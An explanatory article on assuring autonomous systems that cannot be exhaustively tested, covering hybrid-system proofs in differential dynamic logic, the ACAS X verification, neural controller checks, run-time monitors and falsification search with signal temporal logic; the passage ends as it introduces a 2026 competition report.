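# Assurance of autonomous systems that cannot be fully verified: hybrid testing, assurance cases and run-time assurance

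## Why complex autonomous systems cannot be checked exhaustively

Assurance means showing that a system is acceptable for its intended use, and above all that it is safe enough. This is harder for autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots and drones that plan their own routes, than for most machines. They choose their own actions, often in places their designers never saw, and part of their software may be trained on data instead of written by a programmer. Nobody can test such a system in every situation it will meet. Engineers therefore rely on partial methods: proofs about simplified models, tests in simulation and in the field, written arguments that tie the evidence together, and monitors that can take control from the main software during operation.

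The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) distinguishes automated systems, which carry out the specific actions their designers gave them, from autonomous systems, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. Autonomous systems are therefore difficult to test exhaustively, because unanticipated situations are hard to include in a test plan.

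### Testing, proof and what each can establish

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it is the right system for the people who will use it, under realistic conditions. For example, if a delivery robot's specification calls for a stop within one metre, verification tests whether the robot does this. Validation might reveal that a robot that stops one metre from a patient's bed is no use in a hospital ward. The activities that produce such evidence are together called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

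Testing runs the real system. Simulation runs its software against a model of the hardware and surroundings, which is cheaper but less realistic. Formal verification mathematically proves that a model of the system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between testing and proof with a robot's top speed. A test has to use a specific value, such as 2 metres per second, while a proof can leave the top speed as a symbol V and cover every speed from zero to V, for every V. However, the proof applies to the model and cannot establish that the model is realistic.

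One crash is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but a run of successful tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because most systems that move in the physical world have infinitely many possible states and no finite set of tests reaches them all (Platzer, 2012, *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*). Statistical methods can support some inference from successful tests to untested cases, but the number of runs needed rises steeply as the tolerable failure rate falls.

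### A robot that has to stop

Much of the difficulty appears in a small example. A robot drives in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle and must never pass the obstacle's position.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| x | position of the robot | 0 m |
| v | speed of the robot | 2 m/s |
| m | position of the obstacle | 2 m |
| A | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | maximum braking: the deceleration the robot can count on when it brakes fully | 2 m/s² |
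| ε | longest time between two decisions of the controller | 0.5 s |

Position and speed change continuously, according to the equations x′ = v and v′ = a, where ′ means "rate of change" and a is the current acceleration. The controller works in steps, at each decision setting a to a value between −b and A that holds until the next decision. At most ε seconds pass between decisions. Mitsch and colleagues note that without such a bound no guarantee would be possible, because the controller might never run.

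This makes the robot a hybrid system, meaning its state changes both continuously, by physical laws, and in discrete steps, by decisions or mode switches. Each decision alters the robot's motion, which alters the readings the next decision depends on.

Full braking from speed v takes v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres, which is 1 metre with the example values. The gap to the obstacle is 2 metres. A controller that compares only these two distances accelerates, because the gap is twice the stopping distance. Half a second later, the robot has covered 1.125 metres and is moving at 2.5 metres per second. It now needs about 1.56 metres to stop but has only 0.875, so full braking can make the crash less severe but can't prevent it.

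Inspecting the program or the physics alone would not reveal a fault, because the program may have no bug in the usual sense and the braking formula is correct. Platzer's lecture slides, *Logical Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, explain that neither software that never crashes nor the braking formula is enough to make a car safe, because safety depends on their joint behaviour, including the reaction delay. With the example values, the robot needs a gap of about 2.69 metres before it may accelerate for another half second. Mitsch and colleagues have proved, for a richer model with curved paths, that a controller with the right allowance for delay never hits a stationary obstacle.

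The wrong decision came well before the collision, when the robot was still two metres away and could have stopped. A test that ended half a second after that decision would be recorded as a pass.

### How the cases multiply

Suppose the robot's testers care about ten conditions: starting speed, gap, floor surface, slope, load, tyre wear, battery charge, lighting, obstacle material and sensor temperature. Suppose five settings of each are enough. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per test, the full set takes between eighteen and nineteen years of continuous running. Adding two more conditions with five settings each raises this to about 464 years.

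A thousand simulators running in parallel, at a minute per run, could test every combination of the original ten conditions within a week. But an autonomous system can carry the effects of one situation into the next, so a tester may need to try situations in sequence. There are about 95 trillion sequences of just two situations, and testing them all would take the same simulators some 180,000 years. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion.

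Five settings per condition is a simplification. Speed varies continuously, so there are infinitely many untested speeds between any two tested ones. Engineers have long dealt with this by reasoning from one case to similar ones. A faster robot needs more room to stop, so a pass at top speed also covers lower speeds. Decision logic makes this reasoning unreliable. If the controller switches to another mode at 2.2 metres per second, the robot may behave well at 2.0 and 2.5 but badly at 2.21, and you couldn't tell from the two good results.

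### Why no algorithm can settle the question in general

Even when nobody can run every case, a program called a model checker can in principle check all of them at once if the software has a finite number of states. The limits on checking hybrid systems are stricter.

The safety question here is whether any sequence of decisions and motions can lead from a permitted starting state to a forbidden one, such as x > m, which is a question of reachability. A family of such questions is decidable if a single algorithm always finishes and answers every one correctly. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved that reachability is undecidable even for models that look almost trivial, with only a finite-state controller, some ordinary clocks and one stopwatch (a clock that the controller can pause).

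Their argument, given in full in the journal version (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998), turns a computer program into a hybrid system. It starts from a two-counter machine, which has a finite program and two whole-number counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and compare with zero. Even this simple machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever halt. The hybrid model stores a counter value u as the clock reading 2^(1 − u), so counter values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become readings of 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

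Lowering the counter means doubling the clock reading, which requires the stopwatch. Time runs in rounds of four units. If the clock shows r at the start of a round, the controller copies r onto the stopwatch, then in a fresh round holds the stopwatch still until the clock reaches 4. Exactly r units of the round remain, so the controller lets the stopwatch run until the round ends, and it finishes at 2r. To raise the counter, the controller picks a candidate for half the reading, doubles it by the same method, and checks that the result matches the original. One marked state of the hybrid model is then reachable exactly when the counter machine halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such models would therefore also decide whether any counter machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

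The theorem rules out a single method that works for every model, but leaves open the possibility of a proof for any particular one. It also relies on clocks that hold ever finer fractions without error, which no physical clock does. It therefore limits what verification tools can do with this kind of mathematical model, but does not show that any actual robot is beyond analysis. Henzinger and colleagues identified a class of models for which an algorithm always finishes. In that class, each quantity changes at a rate within fixed bounds, the model never compares quantities that change at different rates, and a quantity takes a fresh value whenever the bounds on its rate change.

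The braking robot is not in that class because its speed carries over when the controller switches from acceleration to braking, and the rate at which its position changes depends on that speed. It has still been proved safe, though not by a general decision procedure of this kind. In practice, people often have to supply key steps of a proof, in particular the invariants, which are conditions that stay true throughout the motion. Platzer counts this as a strength, since designers usually know why their system ought to be safe and can state it, but it means that proof takes skilled labour. In *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, Platzer (2025) still describes the verification of hybrid systems as "challenging, even undecidable", and considers the effort worthwhile where mistakes could take lives or lose large sums.

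### Learned parts and open surroundings

Everything so far assumes that someone can write down what the controller does. For a hand-written rule such as "brake if the gap is below three metres", a reviewer can check the code against the requirement. A reviewer cannot do this for a neural network that decides from camera images whether an obstacle is present. Its behaviour comes from a great many numerical weights set by training, and nobody wrote any of them to mean that a glass door counts as an obstacle. There is also no formula that defines an obstacle in terms of pixels, so "detects every obstacle" cannot be stated precisely enough to prove. Mathematicians can prove narrower properties, for instance that a small change in brightness will not alter the network's answer on a given image, but these fall far short of showing that it detects every obstacle.

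Some learned components also keep learning after delivery. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) single these out in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US Air Force's research laboratory, because their response to the same input can change over time, so test results can go out of date. Their proposal includes periodic recertification, and they suggest that testing of such systems may in practice never end. A component that stays fixed after training avoids this problem but still lacks a specification.

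The robot's surroundings also cannot be described in full. People and vehicles on a public street make their own decisions, some in response to the robot, so a complete list of situations would have to include their reactions to its actions. A proof can sometimes replace the list with a bound. Mitsch and colleagues let moving obstacles take any continuous path below a known maximum speed, so one assumption covers infinitely many behaviours. Observation is then needed to check whether every cyclist satisfies that assumption.

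Tate and colleagues propose limiting the conditions in which the system may operate instead. In their example, a reconnaissance drone is first allowed to fly in light winds over flat ground, then in stronger winds or among obstacles but not both, and only later everywhere. The permitted conditions are called the system's operating domain. With a narrower domain, the same evidence covers more of the permitted conditions, but the drone is less useful, and somebody still has to ensure that it stays within the domain.

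### The Defense Department's 2015 strategy

These difficulties were already delaying military projects a decade ago. In May 2015, a working group from across the US armed services and their laboratories drew up the Department of Defense strategy as the groundwork for a research programme. The strategy sets out the needs of people who test such systems and reports no experiments, so it is useful mainly for its description of the problems. The group named four challenges.

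State-space explosion is the multiplication of cases described above, made worse by software that may give different outputs for the same input. Unpredictable environments add situations that unfold over time and actors who respond to the system. Emergent behaviour is the unintended result of interactions, sometimes between factors that look insignificant by themselves. A harmless example would be two robots that block a corridor because each is waiting for the other. The remaining challenge is human-machine communication. In existing systems, the human operator serves as "the ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism". This works less well as the machine's behaviour becomes harder to follow and its contact with the operator more intermittent.

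Testers commonly use design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for choosing a small set of test conditions that reveals how each factor affects the outcome. In discussing emergent behaviour, the group asked what limits this approach has when a system adapts its decisions through "both discrete decision logic and continuous variables" in an unpredictable environment. Elsewhere in the strategy, it stated that these methods lacked the mathematics to produce an affordable set of tests for software that does not behave the same way every time. A simple example is the robot with a mode switch at 2.2 metres per second, where a well-spread sample of speeds can fall on either side of the switch and miss the fault.

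The group set five goals. Developers should write requirements precisely enough for analysis, in mathematical form where possible. They should gather evidence, including proofs, at every level of design instead of leaving it to the final tests. Testers should record results in forms that later stages can reuse, from early simulation to trials on an open range. The last two goals concern run-time assurance and assurance cases, which were then less familiar to military testers. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor can override an untrusted function during operation to keep the system within safe limits. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. In 2025, the Department issued a guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

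In its goal on requirements, the group recommends "hybrid" approaches, meaning ones that combine mathematical statements with statistical ones. In "hybrid system", the word refers to a combination of continuous motion and discrete decisions. These meanings are independent. For example, an analyst can prove properties of a hybrid system without using statistics, or combine proof and statistics to check a payroll program, which has no continuous motion. "Hybrid TEVV" draws on both meanings, since it evaluates continuous variables and discrete decision logic together, often by combining proof with simulation and statistics.

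The working group argued that nobody tests even ordinary safety-critical software exhaustively. Such software goes through reviews, checklists and verification steps that raise confidence without covering every state. The group expected resistance to fielding a system without exhaustive tests, and thought this worry came from a misunderstanding of existing practice.

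## Proving safety for models that mix physics and decision logic

Proof avoids the counting problem because a symbolic argument covers every speed, gap and reaction time at once. André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues have produced a well-developed method for hybrid systems that puts decisions and motion into the same proof. The method takes effort, but its guarantee holds for every run of the model, however long, which no amount of testing can achieve. Researchers in reachability analysis seek a similar guarantee with less human labour and accept less precision in return.

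### A program with physics in it

Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for stating and proving claims about hybrid programs, which combine ordinary programming instructions with differential equations. The program below models the braking robot, and its letters have the same meanings as before.

| Part of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a := −b | brake fully |
| ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) | or, if the robot is standing still, stay there |
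| ∪ (?2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv); a := A) | or, if this test passes, accelerate fully |
| t := 0 | start a stopwatch |
| x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε | move for at most ε seconds, never backwards |
| ( … )* | repeat all of this any number of times |

The sign ∪ marks a free choice, and ? marks a test that a run must pass to continue. The proof must cover every choice, so it applies to a family of controllers, including one that brakes whenever it can. An engineer can later install a more capable planner without a new proof, provided the planner chooses only among these options.

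The safety claim looks like this:

v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [robot] x ≤ m

The square brackets mean "after every run of". A run can end after any number of rounds and at any moment within a round, so the claim means that the robot is never past the obstacle. Angle brackets, as in ⟨robot⟩, mean "after at least one run of", and they express what a system can do. A robot that never moves is safe, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their safe robot can still reach a goal and get through an intersection.

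### The braking proof

The loop can repeat for ever, so nobody can check it round by round. The proof uses a loop invariant instead, a condition that is true at the start, guarantees safety whenever it is true, and stays true through each round. For the robot it is

v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

Dividing by 2b shows that the condition requires the stopping distance v²/(2b) to fit into the remaining gap, m − x. The condition is true at the start by assumption. It guarantees safety because v² is never negative and b is positive, so m − x cannot be negative either. The proof must still show that one round of deciding and moving keeps the condition true.

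The reserve is the difference between the two sides, 2b(m − x) − v², so the invariant is that the reserve is never below zero. The reserve changes at the rate −2bx′ − 2vv′, which equals −2v(a + b). This rate is zero under full braking, when a is −b, and when the robot is standing still, so the reserve stays constant in both cases.

Under full acceleration the reserve shrinks at the rate 2(A + b)v, and v is growing at the same time. Adding this up over t seconds gives a total loss of (A + b)(At² + 2tv), where v is the speed at the moment of the decision. The loss is greatest if the controller doesn't get another turn until the full ε seconds have passed. Acceleration is therefore harmless if the reserve can cover that worst case:

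2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

The program tests this condition, which completes the proof. Dividing the condition by 2b gives the safe distance that Mitsch and colleagues use, except that they require a strictly larger gap because their robot must not touch the obstacle.

For a faster robot, with v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, braking alone needs 10 metres, and the test requires a gap of about 11.4 metres before it allows acceleration. From exactly that gap, a tenth of a second of acceleration takes the robot 1.01 metres forward and up to 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.4 metres to stop, which is the distance it has left. If it had accelerated with a gap of 11 metres, it would have hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s despite braking fully from the next decision on. Designers can also use the formula to see the effect of a slower computer. If it decides only every half second,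 the required gap rises to 17.35 metres.

The proof of the braking step only had to show that the rate of change was zero, without solving the equations of motion. A condition that can be shown to persist in this way is called a differential invariant, and the technique is much more valuable when the motion has no convenient formula. On curved paths, the robot's position involves sines and cosines, which lead to arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this arithmetic by proving that the robot stays inside a square centred on its previous position, with sides twice the distance driven. The square is larger than the region the robot can reach, so their controller is somewhat more conservative than necessary.

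With moving obstacles, the required gap must also include the distance an obstacle can cover before the robot stops. For someone walking towards the robot at 2 m/s, the gap grows from 11.4 to 15.7 metres. The safety claim must change too, since no controller can prevent a person from walking into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues prove what roboticists call passive safety, meaning the robot is never moving when a collision happens. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave enough room for an obstacle with known brakes and reaction time to stop. A test plan can leave open which of these "the robot should not collide with people" means, but a proof can't start until somebody has decided.

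Other logics, such as Hybrid Event-B, can express such models. Richard Banach uses Hybrid Event-B to describe an emergency response by a controller, two drones and three responders, each a separate machine with its own decisions (in Luckcuck and Xu, eds., 2024, *Proceedings of the Sixth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*).

### Computing the reachable states instead

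The braking proof is limited as a general method because somebody had to think of the invariant. In reachability analysis, software does the corresponding work. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach in the next short interval. It then repeats the step from that new set. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period they cover.

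Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to store, so the software encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes. The enclosing set, called an over-approximation, is deliberately too large, so the check can raise a false alarm but can't miss a real collision. The method is useful because an engineer can apply it to a particular controller, with its actual parameter values, without understanding why the controller works. If the check fails, the engineer can use the computed sets to help locate the problem.

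But the excess accumulates. Suppose a robot circles a fixed point at a steady rate and its position is known only to within a small square. The square turns as the robot goes round, so after an eighth of a circle it stands on its corner, and an upright box around it has sides about 1.41 times as long. If the software draws a new box around the previous one after every eighth of a turn, the box has sides sixteen times their original length after one full circle, although the true set has returned to where it started. More elaborate shapes slow this growth but require more computation. The software can also cut the starting set into small pieces and follow each one separately, but with ten pieces per variable, two variables need a hundred runs and six need a million.

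Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, also point out that tools which analyse a neural network together with its physical surroundings give guarantees for only a matter of seconds. A car's cruise control should be safe however long the trip is. Sometimes a tool can remove the time limit. If every state it computes for some later moment lies inside the starting set, the same analysis can be repeated from there indefinitely. This is harder to achieve when excess accumulates in the computed set of states.

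The excess also matters most at the edge of the safe region. A robot moving at 10 m/s with exactly 10 metres left can stop just in time, as the algebra shows. But if the computed set is even a centimetre too large, it extends into the obstacle, and the tool cannot certify that state. Teuber and colleagues found that such errors kept earlier tools from establishing safety over the whole region where a controller can stay safe. They were comparing those tools with their own, but the problem follows from over-approximation itself. They still consider the tools useful for questions with a time limit, and many manoeuvres have one, including the robot's two-second emergency stop.

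### The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The robot's controller was written with a proof in mind, which is rare for industrial systems. A harder test of the method was ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its designers computed the advice in advance by numerical optimisation, with a large penalty for near collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot, and stored the resulting scores in a very large table.

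Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked on this table with the ACAS X development team, as described in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The table had too many entries to prove each one directly, so they worked out, separately from the table, when each piece of advice is certain to prevent a near collision. They could then compare the table's advice with what they had proved.

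The model has two aircraft, an intruder and one that carries ACAS X. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the other aircraft doesn't turn. ACAS X has perfect information about all positions and speeds. The pilot starts to follow most advisories within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravitational acceleration.

Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the worst case the model allows, the pilot accelerates downwards during the reaction time, then pulls up as gently as allowed until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. No permitted flight path goes lower than this one. An imaginary disc with a radius of 500 feet, reaching 100 feet above and below the aircraft, moves along this path. An intruder that is always below or beside the disc is safe from the aircraft, whatever the pilot does within the rules. The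 safe region of the advisory is the set of positions and speeds for which this is true.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), the fuller account, describes each safe region in two ways. The first refers to all future times and positions, which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate. The second consists of plain inequalities that a computer can check billions of times. Algorithms can convert the first form into the second, but they would have taken unreasonably long here, so the researchers constructed the inequalities by hand from the geometry. They then proved in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, that the two descriptions agree.

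The first comparison tested whether each advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. Of about 196 billion states in which no alert was yet active, the table's advice failed this test in roughly 15 billion where a provably safe alternative existed. The designers of ACAS X regarded many of these failures as false alarms because, when the aircraft are still far apart, the system often begins with mild advice to avoid bothering the pilot and strengthens it later if necessary.

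The researchers accepted the criticism and proved new regions for advice that is "safeable", meaning that it is already safe or that later advice can still make it safe. They checked all 648 billion states in the table against these regions, under sixteen combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The computation took about eight days on 480 processor cores. Depending on the combination, they found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most about 0.14 per cent of the states. In a further 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory was safeable, and the researchers did not count these as faults in the table.

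One counterexample from the first comparison has the intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, with the two aircraft closing at 200 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at 1,500. If neither changed course, they would pass each other after twenty seconds with well over 500 feet between them. The table's advice was not to climb. A pilot who obeyed at once would level off at nearly the height the intruder was about to reach, and unless further advice followed, there would be a near collision. The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour by simulation and was correcting it, which confirms that the fault was real but also means that finding it did not require a proof in this case.

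Most counterexamples are less conclusive than this one, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Advice that fails them may still be harmless. The counterexamples were mainly useful as a list of suspicious situations from which the developers could build stress tests of the full system.

The project's theorems cover only the safe regions. For the table there is only the comparison, which Jeannin and colleagues call a thorough test and not a verification, because they checked only the stored states and the system interpolates between them in flight. They also left out the corrections that the system makes in flight, for instance when the ground is near. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later extended the theory in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, using hybrid games, which are models in which the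 participants can make opposing choices.

### When the world departs from the model

These theorems are about a model, so they apply to a real robot only when the model's assumptions hold. If the floor is wet, v′ = −b is false, and a proof that assumes it guarantees nothing about the next stop. Researchers who write such proofs acknowledge this limit. Mitsch and colleagues partly address it by adding uncertainty to the model. They prove versions of their theorems with bounded errors in the robot's sensors and in its response to commands, though those bounds are also assumptions.

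Mitsch and Platzer also offer ModelPlex, which derives run-time checks from the model used in the proof. It turns the hybrid program into a formula that relates the values before and after a step, and the formula is true only if the model allows that step. The resulting formula contains only arithmetic, so the robot can evaluate it in every cycle.

The check on the robot's decisions requires the chosen acceleration to be −b, zero if the robot is at a standstill, or A if the safe-distance test has passed. The system can run this check before the command reaches the motors. The check on the physics compares the measured motion with the equations. A robot that brakes from 10 m/s should be moving at 9.5 m/s a tenth of a second later, within the allowed error. As long as both checks succeed, the real system is behaving like the model and the theorem applies to it. If either fails, a monitor can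 override the controller, typically by braking. A companion tool, VeriPhy, generates the checking code with a proof that covers the whole computation, including rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

In principle, ModelPlex's check shows whether the real system still matches the model used in the proof, but it may detect a mismatch too late. Suppose the wet floor cuts the robot's braking from 5 to 3 m/s². After a tenth of a second the speed is 9.7 instead of 9.5 m/s, and the check fails. But if the robot began to brake with 10 metres left, it now needs 16.7 metres in total and will hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The designers could have avoided this by assuming the weaker brakes from the start, but the robot would then have needed a gap of 18.4 metres instead of 11.4 on every floor, wet or dry. Whether the system can still avoid a collision after a failed check depends on how cautious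 the designers' assumptions were.

### Neural networks inside a proven envelope

The same formulas can be used to prove some learned controllers safe. A neural network is too large and unstructured to reason about by hand in dL, so Teuber and colleagues start from a hybrid program already proved safe for a family of controllers and use ModelPlex to derive the formula for permitted decisions. They then check whether the network's output satisfies the formula for every input that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the network belongs to the proven family, and the guarantee of safety for unlimited time applies to it too.

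If a network drove the braking robot, the check would cover every combination of speed and gap for which v² ≤ 2b(m − x). For each combination, the network would have to brake, stand still, or accelerate with the safe-distance test passed. Existing tools for checking networks cannot handle the v² because they accept only linear conditions, in which no variable is squared or multiplied by another. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm that replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, passes these to an existing tool, and then checks exactly whether each apparent violation is real.

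They tried this on networks that other researchers had trained to give advice in the style of ACAS X. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 units, or 270 in total. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off), so a network has up to 2²⁷⁰ on-off patterns, an 82-digit number. In practice the software has to examine only a small fraction of these, but the worst case explains why larger networks are harder to verify.

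For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks passed, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took around twenty minutes. The other six networks were unsafe, and the software mapped every region of inputs where they fail. This took about four to five and a half hours per network and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions in each. In one failure, the pilot has been told to climb and the network then advises a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The two successful proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" output, and when the researchers allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks too.

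Another of their experiments is a good argument for proof over testing. They trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. The researchers say they found the problem only through verification.

These networks, with 270 units, were the largest the team had verified. Earlier work with guarantees for unlimited time had not gone beyond about 30 units in similar settings. Some tools handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check a much narrower property: whether small changes to one particular input can alter the output. More computing power would not remove every difficulty. Teuber and colleagues say a shortage of networks that are actually safe for unlimited time is holding them back from further case studies.

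When a network can't be proved safe this way, the formula can still restrict its actions during operation. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes two ways to do this. VeriPhy can check each action and replace it if it is unsafe. This is more conservative than necessary for a network that rates several possible actions, since the second-best action may be safe. The alternative is to remove the unsafe actions first and let the network choose among the rest.

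### Where its advocates would use proof

In *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues recommend theorem proving as a complement to established methods of aerospace verification. None of the other researchers discussed here proposes to replace testing either. On the evidence so far, proof works best for compact safety rules where the physics is well understood, such as when a robot may accelerate or when a climb will clear another aircraft.

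Some robots and vehicles now use foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad data to interpret language or images. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) see severe problems of scale in verifying such models directly, and problems in specifying what the models should do. They propose not letting the foundation model control the system directly, having it pass on its results in an explicit form that other software can check, and reserving formal proof for the smaller components and interfaces around it.

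## Searching for failures with tests of continuous and discrete behaviour

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system. Their article continues earlier work with Assaf Marron.

Sifakis and Harel see no modelling framework that can adequately describe a complete autonomous system, so a proof about the whole system would have no model to apply to. A driverless car, for example, has to interpret its sensor readings, keep a model of its surroundings up to date, choose among goals, plan manoeuvres and manage its stored knowledge, in cycles that may last only a tenth of a second. It also shares the road with other agents, whose number keeps changing.

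A simulator only has to produce the next state from the current one, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, so it can include detailed physical models and the system's actual software. Engineers don't have to simplify the system until a theorem prover can handle it. A simulation can reveal that the planner reacts badly to a flicker in the camera's output, even if no engineer thought of that failure.

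Sifakis and Harel's argument is conditional on testing autonomous systems against explicit criteria. Tests of ordinary hardware and software have such criteria, for example for coverage, so testers know what they have exercised and what remains. Sifakis and Harel say that providing equivalent criteria for autonomous systems requires much more powerful modelling and testing techniques. Driving a great many miles and counting the crashes would not be enough.

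### Scoring a run

A systematic search needs a way to measure how close each run came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and it defines how to compute a robustness score from any recorded run. A positive score means the run met the requirement, a negative score means the run violated it, and the size of the score is the margin.

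| Requirement | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the quantity h is not negative now | the value of h |
| not φ | φ is false | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of the two scores |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment between a and b seconds from now | the smallest score of φ in that period |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment between a and b seconds from now | the largest score of φ in that period |

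Suppose the robot must keep a gap of at least 2 metres from an obstacle for 10 seconds. In STL this is G[0,10] (gap − 2 ≥ 0). If the smallest gap during the run is 2.6 metres, the score is 2.6 − 2 = +0.6. If the gap shrinks to 1.7 metres for an instant, the score is −0.3, however large the gap is the rest of the time.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the start and none later, the car peaks at 119.6 and scores about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores about −0.2. A pass/fail test would record the first run only as a pass, while the score shows that it almost failed.

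### Why the score goes flat across mode switches

The robot must also meet a discrete requirement to enter brake mode within 0.5 seconds of detecting an obstacle. A mode has no natural margin, so a simple scoring rule gives +1 when the robot is in brake mode and −1 when it is not. A robot that switches after 0.05 seconds scores +1, as does one that switches after 0.49 seconds, but one that switches after 0.51 seconds scores −1. Because the score stays the same until the robot fails, it doesn't show which changes to the test would bring the robot closer to failure.

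Combining the requirements does not help, because the combined score is the smallest of the individual scores. A run with a gap score of +0.6 and a brake score of +1 gets +0.6, so the search follows the gap score and ignores late braking. Different units cause a similar problem. If one margin is 0.6 metres and another is 300 revolutions per minute, the combined score is 0.6, even if the motor is closer to its limit in practical terms.

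Researchers deal with flat scores by using a hybrid distance, which consists of the number of mode switches separating the system from a forbidden mode and the system's distance from the condition that triggers the next of those switches. Suppose the robot steers around an obstacle instead of braking whenever it has at least 1.5 metres of free space at its side. It brakes on time in two tests, one with 0.4 metres of side clearance and the other with 1.4 metres, so both score +1. Both runs are one switch away from a violation, but the hybrid distance also shows that the first is 1.1 metres from the trigger and the second only 0.1. The search can therefore widen the clearance until the robot steers when it should have braked.

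*Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent* (2011) divides the task similarly, first choosing a sequence of modes and then searching for the run with the lowest score within that sequence. Both techniques require a list of modes and the conditions for switching between them, which a planner made of one large neural network may not have.

### The search loop

Falsification is an automated search for inputs that make a system break a stated requirement. The engineer first describes the possible inputs by a limited set of numbers. In the car example, seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds, define the whole input, and the software fills in the values between them. The search then repeats four steps:

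1. Simulate the system with one choice of inputs.
2. Compute the robustness score of the run.
3. Stop if the score is negative, since this run is a counterexample, or if the budget of simulations is used up.
4. Otherwise use the scores so far to choose the next inputs.

Suppose the robot brakes fully from 10 m/s when it is 13 metres from an obstacle, and the search varies the floor's grip.

| Simulation | Braking on this floor | Smallest gap | Score for "at least 2 m" |
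|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 m/s² | 3.0 m | +1.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 m/s² | 2.6 m | +0.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 m/s² | 1.9 m | −0.1 |

The drop from +1.0 to +0.6 shows which direction to continue in. With ten or twenty inputs, the direction is much harder to find because the score can have many local low points and sudden jumps. The main tools differ mostly in how they carry out step 4. S-TaLiRo and Breach, two long-established toolboxes, use general-purpose numerical optimisation. ARIsTEO builds a faster-running approximation of the simulator, searches that, and then checks any failure on the original. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) reported in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that guiding the search by robustness found failures more consistently than uniform random sampling.

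### The 2026 falsification competition

Developers compare such tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for software that verifies hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the competition's falsification category. Eight tools took part, each with ten attempts per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers reran many of the reported failures to confirm them.

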